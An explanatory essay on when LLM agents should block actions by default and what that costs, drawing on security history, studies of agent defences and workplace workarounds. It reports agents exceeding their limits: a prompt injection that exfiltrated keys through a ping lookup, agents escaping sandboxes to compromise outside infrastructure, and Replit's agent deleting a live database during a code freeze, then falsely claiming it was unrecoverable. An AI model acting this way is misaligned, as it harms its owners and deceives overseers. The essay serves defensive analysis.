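# Restrictive defaults in LLM security: when to block under uncertainty, and what blocking costs

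## What a restrictive default is and which uncertainties it answers

In computer security, a default is what a system does when nobody has given it a rule for the case at hand. Many people now use large language models (LLMs) as agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, an email account or a web browser. Cases without a rule are common for these agents because nobody can list in advance every action they might attempt. A restrictive default blocks an action unless someone has shown it to be acceptable, while a permissive default allows it unless someone has shown it to be unacceptable.

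Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "tidy the project folder". The agent moves and renames some files, then proposes to delete a directory called "results-old". The developer's policy, the set of rules for what the agent may do, lets it edit source files and keeps it out of the folder that holds passwords. No rule mentions "results-old", which may be clutter or may hold the only copy of last year's measurements. A permissive default allows the deletion because no rule forbids it, while a restrictive default blocks it until the developer or a new rule permits it.

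Either default can be wrong. If the directory is clutter, blocking the deletion stops a legitimate action, which is a false positive. If the directory holds the measurements, allowing the deletion permits a harmful action, which is a false negative. As long as the rules don't cover the case, a developer can only reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Developers usually build a restrictive default with an allowlist, a list of what the policy permits, and block everything else. They must separately decide what the system does when the check itself fails. A system that fails closed blocks the action in that case. For example, if the agent sends the proposed deletion to a second program for review, the system blocks the deletion if that program crashes, times out or cannot reach a verdict. The two decisions are independent, so even a careful allowlist gives no protection while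 the checker is down if the software then lets everything through.

### Where the default sits

Developers set defaults at several points between a user and a harmful outcome. One is the code that validates inputs and tool calls (an agent's requests to use a tool, with their arguments). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, places a small trusted program called a reference monitor there to check every request against the policy before anything runs. The paper treats the model as untrusted, so the rules have to hold whatever the model outputs. It also recommends rejecting any input that fails explicit acceptance criteria instead of guessing how to repair it.

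Agent permissions are another such point. OpenAI describes the network policy under which its own staff run Codex, its coding agent: the policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The treatment of unfamiliar domains is the default, and it is restrictive even though nothing is refused outright, since the connection waits for a decision. (It also depends on someone reading the request, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.)

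A request filter uses a classifier to check what the user has typed before the model answers, and it may block an answer about, for example, software exploits or virology. Even before that, the developer decides who gets access to the model. A restrictive default at this stage means withholding the model, or its most dangerous functions, until applicants have shown who they are and what they want it for.

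### Unclear requirements, unclear intent, unclear capability

"Uncertainty" covers three different problems here, and a block does something different for each.

Requirements are unclear when the rule is vague or doesn't cover the case, as with "results-old". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents often face this problem because their tasks aren't fixed in advance. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can settle its permissions before installation. But if a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, the right policy is to let it open that issue, write in the comment box and touch nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user stated the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has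 to change, and by then the agent has already read text from outside.

More formal rules narrow the gap without closing it. A machine can reliably enforce only a policy that has precise terms and refers to a known list of actions, such as system calls or file paths. "Do not share sensitive data" meets neither condition. What counts as sensitive depends on the document and the recipient, so whoever translates the sentence into formal policy has to pick a meaning, perhaps every file with a certain label. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the translation is correct only if the sentence and the formal policy agree on what to permit in every state that the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the sentence is ambiguous, and any automated judge will sometimes be wrong. Existing tools typically give the translation to an LLM and do not validate the result. *Reframing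 LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a recall of 70.96% for LLM-written rules in AgentSpec, a policy language for agents, which means that the LLM left out nearly three in ten of the necessary constraints. The default applies to any action that a missing constraint should have covered.

Intent is unclear when the system cannot verify who is asking or where an instruction came from. A defender testing a server and a thief may ask for working exploit code in the same words. Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an LLM reads so that it will follow them. The attack works because the LLM receives the user's task and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are commands.

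*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an attacker hid a prompt in a code file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the prompt and read secret keys from a configuration file. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up the other computer's name before contacting it. The agent put the keys into that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

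A system cannot ignore every instruction it finds while working, because agents are useful partly for following some of them. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Tool documentation is also meant to change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by the source of the text and how far it changes the task. A browser has decent evidence about sources, since a web page usually loads its scripts from explicit addresses over an authenticated connection. An agent has little comparable evidence about a sentence in the middle of an email. Treating everything retrieved as data and never as instruction would block many injections, but also a good deal of ordinary work.

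Capability is unclear when nobody knows how much harm a model could do with the access, or the answer, it is about to get. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an example involving OpenAI's own agents. They were running in sandboxes, environments that limit which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off. They had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach a shared service for fetching software packages. They used it to communicate between supposedly separate runs and to send requests to the outside. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper reasonably attributes the failure to gaps in the boundary, but weaker agents might not have exploited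 those gaps. How much access is safe to grant therefore depends on an estimate of the agents' ability, which can be badly wrong.

To resolve the uncertainty, someone has to write a clearer rule, ask the user, authenticate a source, or test what the model can do, depending on the case. A block keeps things as they are until then but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Better models won't always resolve it either. Wang and colleagues point out that no model can supply the user's circumstances if the prompt leaves them out.

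### Fail-safe defaults and the robustness principle

The preference for blocking predates LLMs by half a century. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a survey of how computers protect stored information, which included eight design principles. One of these was fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and specify the conditions for allowing it, rather than allow access by default and list the exceptions.

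They gave two reasons. The first is that designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and it is safer for those to start out closed. The second is that mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and people notice that quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal.

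The argument that wrong refusals get noticed is weaker for agents than it was for people at terminals. A person who is wrongly refused will complain, but an agent may just try something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this as intended behaviour, in which the system blocks a risky action and Claude looks for another route. Anyone who could correct the rule may then never learn of a wrong block. Allowlists can also hide wrongly granted permissions, such as the one for ping. Saltzer and Schroeder associated this kind of unnoticed error with lists of exclusions.

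Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Fail-safe defaults apply to cases that no rule mentions, while least privilege limits what the rules grant. An allowlist that permits every shell command with any argument follows the fail-safe default but still grants nearly all access. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

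The engineers who built the early internet also faced unclear rules, but they chose a permissive default for incoming messages. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel acknowledged that readers might interpret it differently, so he asked each implementation to be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Under this rule, which became known as the robustness principle, a program should follow the specification strictly in what it sends and accept imperfect messages from others. The policy suited a young network, where a usable protocol was worth far more than a flawless document.

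*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes what went wrong later. It was written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the design of internet standards. When receivers silently accept faulty messages, the programmers whose software sent them never learn of the fault. The faulty programs spread, and new programs must then accommodate the fault to communicate at all. For example, some servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended in an empty extension, although extensions may come in any order. These servers were so common that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. Thomson and Schinazi recommend fatal errors for conditions that a specification does not cover, so that somebody notices and fixes either the program or the specification.

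The document's argument has limits that matter for LLM systems. It applies only where people can update the software and the rules, and it calls for strictness that the specification firmly supports. The document also describes a strict rule that failed. The standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its whole session on receiving an invalid update. Few implementers complied. Many operators instead treated the affected route as withdrawn and kept the session running, and a later standard adopted that practice with precise rules. The board's approval of the document was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted how widely its advice applies.

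Most of the faulty messages in this history came from honest programmers, and Thomson and Schinazi never proposed tolerating deliberate attacks. An agent that is liberal in what it accepts will accept planted instructions as well as clumsy ones, so tolerance is riskier for agents than it was for the early internet. The lesson about feedback needs less adjustment. Strictness still improves a system only if the error reaches a person who can change the rule.

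### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

Most commercial agents fall between the two poles. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and classified their defaults by how each system behaves before the user configures anything. An open default allows all actions and leaves the user to add limits, as in Aider, a command-line coding tool that came without a sandbox. A partial default allows common actions and blocks dangerous ones, as in Claude Code. A closed default denies actions until someone configures them, as in Codex. A tiered default varies by layer, as in OpenClaw, an agent framework that denied actions by default at the agent level but allowed the tools inside its sandbox.

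Surveys of defaults go out of date quickly. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, the product asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, which the company called "purposefully conservative". In August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Users can still choose to approve most edits, commands and network access themselves, and Anthropic says that rules denying an action apply in every mode. "Partial" remains a reasonable label, but in March the developer with the untidy folder would have seen a prompt about "results-old", whereas under auto mode the classifier makes that decision.

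Codex has moved less. OpenAI documents a default with network access off and a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent to the current workspace. Under the "on-request" setting, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. The "results-old" directory lies inside the workspace, so on this description Codex could delete it without asking. Calling a default "closed" is therefore of little use to a user who doesn't know which actions it restricts.

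Most of the products that Wang and colleagues examined let users widen permissions during a session, often by clicking "always allow", and users rarely narrow them again. As approvals accumulate, even systems with closed defaults become more permissive.

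## The case for restricting when requirements are unclear

There are four reasons to start with a restrictive default, even if users later loosen it. People who write rules cannot foresee every harmful case. Attackers look for the cases they missed. Wrongful permissions tend to go unnoticed, while users notice and report wrongful blocks. Someone can usually lift a block, but some harms are permanent.

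Together, these four premises imply that a false negative is usually worse than a false positive. But a developer could accept them and still expect nearly all the actions the default blocks to be legitimate.

### Why the two errors differ

Suppose the developer with the untidy folder tries to protect it with a list of forbidden commands, including "rm", the usual command for deleting files. The agent can still delete "results-old" with a short Python script, or by synchronising the folder with a copy that lacks it. To make the list safe, the developer would have to think of every such route. An allowlist will have gaps too, but it blocks whatever the developer forgets to include, so an omission usually causes only a delay.

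Gaps matter more when an attacker is looking for them. An honest user might never run into an unusual way of deleting a directory, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Marcus Ranum's 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* describes permitting by default as an arms race in which the defender is always trying to catch up. Attackers can still look for gaps in an allowlist, as the attack that used "ping" showed, but they are limited to misusing what is on the list, and the defender can read that list too.

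Saltzer and Schroeder relied on the premise that mistaken refusals are easier to notice than mistaken permissions. Shen's *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* warns that permissions granted by mistake can stay hidden until a security incident. If this is right, the errors of a loose policy accumulate over time, while people correct those of a strict one.

The last premise is that wrongly blocking an action is easier to undo than wrongly allowing it. If the system blocks the deletion of some clutter, the developer can approve it a minute later, but nobody can recover deleted measurements that were never backed up. Leaks can't be fully undone either. The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, but can't take back the files that the thief has already copied.

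### ContextCov and the instruction "Use pnpm"

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applies this reasoning to coding agents. Many software projects now have a file, often called AGENTS.md, where developers tell agents how to work on the code. Agents read these files but frequently break the rules in them, because other text in a long session crowds the rules out or because nearby code follows a different pattern. ContextCov turns the rules into automatic checks.

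ContextCov converts the file's instructions into code checks. It starts with the headings, since "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. An LLM then rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense alone, and a second step writes code to check it. For rules about commands, ContextCov puts a small wrapper in front of the real program. When the agent types "npm", the wrapper runs first, and if the command breaks a rule, it prints the rule and doesn't start the real program.

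Some instructions have several reasonable meanings. The programs pnpm, npm, yarn and bun all install code libraries for JavaScript projects. A developer who writes "Use pnpm" may want to rule out npm, or every alternative, or only the alternatives in one directory. ContextCov takes the strictest reading and blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project.

Sharma accepts that this will block some legitimate commands. A developer who knows the context can correct a false positive by rewriting the instruction or marking an exception. A false negative goes unnoticed, and the violations accumulate and make the code harder to maintain. Sharma also regards the ambiguity as a defect in the file, which the block exposes. The agent can propose better wording, but a person should review it. Otherwise, the agent could remove a rule simply because the rule blocked it.

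ContextCov blocks when the scope of a rule is unclear, but only warns when it is unclear whether the agent has broken the rule. For example, one rule in Sharma's examples forbids a software component from using another component's storage keys. Checking it requires judging what the code is for, so ContextCov asks an LLM and only issues a warning, to avoid blocking legitimate changes.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in 12 Python projects. The same agent worked in three set-ups: with the instruction file alone, with an LLM critic that reviewed its changes, and with ContextCov's checks. The critic and ContextCov could each send the agent back for up to five rounds of corrections.

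| Set-up | Final changes with no violations | Bugs fixed | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| LLM critic | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

With strict enforcement, the agent fixed 13 more bugs than with the file alone, a statistically significant difference before correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.031). Most of the gain came from two large projects, django and sympy. In pylint, which had only six tasks, the number fixed fell from three to none.

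The compliance figures need more caution. Changes counted as free of violations if they passed ContextCov's own checks, and only the ContextCov agent had received feedback from those checks while working. Some of its lead therefore comes from having had feedback from the same checks that graded it. Sharma also estimated how often the checks were wrong by running them on the projects' existing code, where they flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined 384 of these and judged 82.81% correct, so about one flag in six was a false positive. That rate applies to flags on existing code, most of which an agent would never have touched, so it doesn't measure how often a strict reading like the one of "Use pnpm" would stop legitimate work.

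The test provides even less evidence about ambiguous rules. The 12 projects had no instruction files when their bugs were reported, so Sharma had an LLM write them from contributor guides and configuration files and told it to extract only explicit rules. This suits the paper's main purpose of making agents follow rules that are already clear. Sharma states that underspecified constraints cannot be enforced reliably without more information about what their author intended, yet ContextCov enforces "Use pnpm", which is underspecified.

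The two positions are compatible if the strict reading is provisional. ContextCov picks the reading whose errors are easiest to see, without determining what the developer meant, and relies on the developer to correct it. If the developer never reviews it, the project is left with a rule that nobody chose.

The example also leaves much of the security argument untested. Sharma assumes an honest agent and a project free of attackers, and the harm is mostly untidy code, which developers can repair. An agent could bypass the wrapper by using npm's full file path. The case for strictness in ContextCov therefore rests almost entirely on visibility rather than on the risk of attacks or permanent harm.

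### When translation makes a rule weaker

ContextCov deliberately makes vague rules stricter, but LLMs that translate rules without such a policy can make them looser. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave Claude 372 sentences about who may do what and asked it to turn them into code that a standard program, Open Policy Agent, could enforce. In the simplest set-up, Claude received one prompt per sentence, with instructions to preserve the meaning and deny access by default.

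Claude produced code for only 77 of the sentences, and all 77 policies compiled. Eight of the sentences prohibited something, and for five of those (the 62.5% reported in the study) the code did not contain a correct prohibition. Eight cases are too few to establish a general rate, but the errors show that a policy can compile and still omit part of the rule it translates.

When the policy "Nurses may not change prescriptions" is turned into code, the typical error is to leave out the prohibition and rely on a default that denies access unless some rule allows it. This works as long as no rule lets a nurse change anything. But if an administrator later adds "Ward staff may change prescriptions", nurses gain access too, because they are ward staff and no rule specifically prohibits them. The restrictive default keeps the missing prohibition hidden until someone grants a broader permission.

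Other translations lost a qualifier. "Managers may approve leave for their team" can become a rule that lets every manager approve anyone's leave. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that the code omitted the condition in three of five sentences that depended on ownership, such as a person's "own records", and four of nine that depended on status, such as "pending" orders. A restrictive default can't repair this error, because a rule covers the case and grants too much access.

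Their own system did better by not guessing what unclear requirements mean. It splits each sentence into parts, including the person, action, resource and any conditions, then checks the code for conditions the sentence seems to require. If it can't identify the person, action or resource, it stops and tells the administrator what is missing. It wrote correct prohibitions in seven of the eight cases and kept all the ownership and status conditions.

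This strictness led the system to reject 166 of the 372 sentences, about 45%, although the researchers had kept only sentences in which the dataset's annotations named all three parts. The system produced a fully correct policy for 50.3% of the sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. "Correct" here means that the code passed automated checks and tests, which the researchers distinguish from matching the sentence's meaning exactly. An organisation using the system would avoid many silent permissions, but an administrator would have to rewrite a large share of its rules by hand.

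### A check that blocks when it fails

A system also needs a response for when its checker produces nothing usable. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in ResGate, a defence against what it calls resource hijacking. In this attack, someone persuades an agent to use its owner's resources for them. The agent might refuse to reveal the password for a cloud account but still run the attacker's job on that account.

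ResGate examines each request before the agent starts. A small LLM records in a fixed format whether the request involves a valuable resource, what kind, and what the user wants to do with it. Ordinary code then compares that record with an allowlist, using an identity supplied by the login system and ignoring claims in the request such as "I am authorised". If the LLM's answer is unreadable or the call to it still fails after three retries, ResGate classes the request as uncertain and rejects it.

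On the OpenClaw agent framework, ResGate cut the average attack success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. Average success on authorised tasks fell only from 90.4% to 89.3%, but the results varied by task type. Success fell from 95.3% to 78.0% on tasks that involved communicating with other people, and rose from 85.3% to 97.3% on tasks that used infrastructure. A filter that only blocks requests shouldn't make an agent more capable, so some of these changes probably reflect variation between runs.

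The test also made authorisation unusually easy to judge. Every attack came from someone who was only allowed to check a resource's status, and every legitimate task came from a user who was allowed to do anything. Real organisations have many people with partial permissions, who are allowed to use a resource for one purpose but not another. ResGate's LLM records the purpose of a request, but the allowlist doesn't use it.

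ResGate fails closed when the LLM's check visibly breaks down, but this doesn't catch a wrong answer in the right format. Given the permissions in the test, an attack could succeed only through such an answer, with the LLM misclassifying it as a status check or as involving no valuable resource. The LLM also outputs a confidence score, but ResGate doesn't use it when deciding whether to block.

### Two cases of access wider than intended

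In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. At the time, Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything during a "code freeze".

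The agent also falsely said that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

SaaStr's instructions were clear, but nobody had settled whether an agent building an app should be able to alter live data, and Replit's design allowed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases. Replit now documents a closed default for live data, under which the agent can read a copy but cannot modify the original. Changes to the database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the app and approves them.

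This default would have prevented the deletion of the live records. It would not have enforced the code freeze, since the agent could still edit code, or stopped the agent from making a false statement about recovery. The agent can still damage the development database. The approval step has risks too. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in that column.

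In the second case, people wrongly believed that the default was closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated systems. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

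A network that refused outside connections would have blocked the route the models used. Anthropic says they went through an open path and didn't need to break out of a sealed environment. But writing "no internet access" in a prompt doesn't close a connection, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew this one was open. Choosing a closed default would not have been enough without testing that it worked. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them could have helped.

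Even a tested block has limits. According to Anthropic, the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face earlier in July left their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A closed network also makes some tests less realistic, and Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk.

This case is the best evidence here that wrongly granted permissions go unnoticed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The incidents involved only six of the runs, so ordinary sampling would probably have missed them. A blocked connection, by contrast, might have produced an error message in the first few minutes.

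### When the premises hold

A developer can't list every way to delete a directory, or every command that a legitimate task will need. Either default will therefore produce errors. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system rejected nearly half of its sentences with no attacker present. Which errors matter more depends on how often each kind occurs and how serious it is. A break-even probability helps compare them, because it is the probability of harm above which blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing.

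The claim about attackers depends on whether they can reach the system. An agent that reads email from strangers is constantly exposed to attackers, while one that edits its owner's private notes may never encounter any. Attackers who can reach a system can also exploit its strictness. If a service rejects every request while its checker is down, anyone who can crash the checker can stop all the legitimate work that depends on the service.

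The case for restricting assumes that wrongful blocks are visible, and of its premises this one most needs deliberate design. ContextCov sends its error message to the agent, so the developer may never hear about a faulty rule. The system has to log the block and show it to someone with the authority to change the policy. Even then, Shen notes that administrators sometimes grant too much access when they fix a wrongful denial, and *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) cites anecdotal evidence that fixes are only occasionally correct. A hurried fix can therefore replace a visible block with excess access that goes unnoticed.

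Some people can override a restriction more easily than others. A developer can correct an instruction like "Use pnpm" by editing one line. An employee using an agent that the company's security team configured may have to file a request and wait for days, and a member of the public may have nobody to ask. A restrictive default is easier to justify when the person it blocks can quickly get a decision from someone who understands the task.

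Whether harm is permanent also needs to be checked case by case. SaaStr recovered data that had seemed permanently lost, so it mainly lost time and trust. Good backups can make a permissive default reasonable for actions that would otherwise be too dangerous. They do little to limit the harm from disclosure, because restoring a file doesn't remove anyone else's copy.

Blocking can also cause permanent harm. Suppose a company discovers at night that someone has stolen one of its passwords, and its agent proposes to disable the account. No rule covers the action, so the agent waits until morning for approval while the thief copies customer records. The delay does far more harm than a mistaken lockout would have. A restrictive default suits the deletion of "results-old" because the deletion can wait another day. For urgent work, the developer needs to decide in advance which actions the agent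 may take when nobody is available to approve them.

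## The case that excessive restriction defeats itself

Someone whose legitimate work is blocked can report the block, wait, or work around it. The case for restricting relies on people reporting it. Critics of strict security rules expect many people to work around it instead, because their managers judge them on the work they finish. The rule then protects nothing, and the people who could correct it don't learn that it blocked legitimate work. On this view, an organisation may be safer with a looser rule that people follow than with a strict one they evade.

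An early version of the argument concerned passwords. If a company makes its staff choose a complicated new password every month, some of them will write it on a note next to the screen, where any visitor can read it. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse surveyed users about their passwords for a 1999 article, "Users Are Not the Enemy". According to Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), they found that users got around password rules because they had little motivation to follow them and poorly understood the threats. Adams and Sasse also warned that many security policies turn users and security staff into adversaries.

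### What people do when a rule gets in the way

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All of them knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had responded with methods the company didn't prescribe.

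One employee had learned to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so that it would get through the company's filter. Thirteen employees described people using colleagues' accounts because their own took too long to set up. One new team member got access after about four months, shortly before he was due to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made substitutes "shadow security". They often protect less than their users believe. For example, an employee who carries files on an unencrypted memory stick and deletes them afterwards may think the risk is gone. Managers went along with such practices because they valued productivity too. Eight participants felt the company ignored the security concerns they raised.

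This weakens the premise that people notice and report wrongful blocks. Everyone on a team may know that a rule is unworkable while the security department hears nothing and concludes that the rule is fine. The exact numbers should be read with some caution because the participants all came from one company and volunteered through its newsletter. The interviewers also didn't encourage them to admit breaking rules, so 43 may be too low. More importantly, the study counted workarounds but didn't count the breaches that resulted from them.

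*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation of why people follow some rules and not others. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't comply. The main factors were the personal costs and benefits to the employee and those the employee perceived for the organisation. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a point and then comply less, so an organisation has a limited amount of compliance to draw on and should use it where it matters most.

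Under this theory, one rule can cause another to fail. An employee who must justify every website that an AI agent visits may lose patience and approve the agent's request for access to the customer database without reading it.

The theory is plausible, but 17 interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is or how much of it a given rule uses. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on the theory, suggests why both would be hard to measure. The burdens on users include mental effort, delays and having to restart a task, and what matters is how large these seem to the user.

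### What a minute a day costs

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether security advice would be worth the effort if everyone followed it. One example was the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He calculated that if this took each of the 180 million adults online in the US one minute a day, and their time was worth $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, it would cost $15.9 billion a year. He put the direct losses from phishing at $60 million a year, so the advice would cost about 265 times as much as it saved even if it prevented all of them.

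Victims also lose time. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. That averages out to 2.22 minutes per user per year, compared with 365 minutes for following the advice.

Let *p* be the share of people whom an attack harms each year and *H* the harm to each victim. A rule that lowers *p* by Δ*p* is worthwhile only if it burdens each person by less than Δ*p* × *H* per year. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours from each victim, even a rule that stops it completely should take each person no more than about one second a day. Banks also usually refunded the stolen money, which gave individuals less reason to bother. Herley therefore considers users who ignore such advice rational rather than lazy.

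He made a similar point about false positives. Browsers warn users about websites whose security certificates have expired or don't match the site's name. Phishing sites at the time hardly ever used certificates, so nearly all the warnings concerned legitimate sites, and he found no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm. He concluded that users had good reason to find the warnings unhelpful, but not that browsers could do without certificates.

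The $60 million in the phishing calculation is what criminals stole from a population that already had some defences, so it is an upper limit only on what additional advice could save. Losses might have been much higher without those defences, and the calculation therefore doesn't show that people should drop the precautions they already take.

The result also depends on the harm being rare and fairly small. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees bans AI tools, and the ban costs each of them ten minutes a day over 220 working days. At $50 an hour, the ban costs about $1.8 million a year. If a source code leak would cost the company $20 million, the ban pays for itself once it lowers the yearly probability of a leak by a little over nine percentage points. If a leak would cost only $1 million, the ban would lose money even if it prevented one every year.

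### Why restrictions accumulate

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why evidence alone isn't enough to identify and remove a rule that does more harm than good. For example, to refute the claim that an agent must have no network access to be secure, someone would have to find a secure agent that has network access. But nobody can observe that an agent is secure, because a year without an attack doesn't rule out an attack tomorrow.

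A single successful attack on an agent without network access would show that cutting off the network is not enough. New attacks can therefore always justify another restriction, but no observation can prove that an old one was unnecessary.

The weaker claim that a restriction "improves" security is also hard to disprove. If agents with and without the restriction are successfully attacked equally often, its defenders can reply, perhaps correctly, that it is a backup for when other defences fail, that attackers currently have easier routes, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Herley proposes stating in advance when the restriction should make a visible difference. For instance, a developer could predict that an allowlist will at least halve the attack success rate over 1,000 attempted prompt injections, which a test could then prove wrong.

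People who mistake sufficient measures for necessary ones can demand the impossible. Using a different random password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from exposing the others. But a user with 100 accounts and fairly strong passwords would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley acknowledges that none of this makes any particular restriction useless. It is just as hard to prove that a restriction is unnecessary, since that also requires a system known to be secure. He is mainly concerned with measures that repeatedly take people's time. If a developer builds an unnecessary safeguard once and it then runs unattended, little is lost.

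People who write the rules also have little incentive to remove them. If a security manager lifts a restriction and a breach follows, colleagues will blame the manager. If the restriction stays, other departments lose time, and Kirlappos and colleagues report that organisations don't track this effort. In his 2009 paper, Herley compares rule writers to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each of them treats users' attention as free. He adds that retiring old advice is like declassifying a document, because the person who decides to do it bears all of the downside and gets none of the benefit.

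Companies that sell agents, by contrast, may gain by restricting too little. A customer trying out an agent notices every interruption but may never notice that a permission is too broad. If the agent later deletes the customer's data, the customer bears much of the loss.

Widely used tools leave a good deal of access open. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an MCP server on someone's computer runs with that person's permissions, although the specification warns that tools can execute arbitrary code. This is convenient because the tools work without further set-up, but users have to add any limits themselves. Vendors have an incentive to make their tools convenient, so their choice of default is no more neutral than a security department's, although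 that incentive doesn't prove that commercial pressure produced this or any other default.

### Unapproved AI at work

If the critics are right, we should expect employees to often use AI even when their companies ban it. Surveys show that unapproved use, which researchers call shadow AI, is common. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, led by researchers at the University of Melbourne. Canale and Soulis report that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

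These figures don't show how many people evade bans, because an employee can also break a policy by pasting customer data into a tool the employer allows. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, which summarises the same survey, only 40% of people said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI. Canale and Soulis also cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one in five organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI but only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. Much shadow AI may therefore come from missing rules rather than from people evading strict ones.

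There is less evidence about people who work under an actual ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Some of the eight said they used it secretly. Participants didn't want to give up the productivity gain, which was especially important to them because of their disability. One, who sometimes supervised other employees, had deliberately ignored colleagues' use of AI and expected to keep doing so as long as they used it responsibly. Managers who tolerated shadow security behaved similarly, but this sample is too small and specific to estimate how often people evade bans.

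Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung imposed a company-wide ban on generative AI in 2023 after learning that employees had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. Because the leak happened before the ban, the case also illustrates the danger of a permissive rule. Showing that the ban defeated itself would require comparing how much code employees leaked before it with how much they leaked afterwards, including through personal phones and accounts.

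Canale and Soulis argue that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. They cite a model of how companies govern the AI tools that employees bring to work, in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as baseline measures do. The result depends on the numbers the modellers put in, so it shows that a ban could fail in this way but not how often real bans do.

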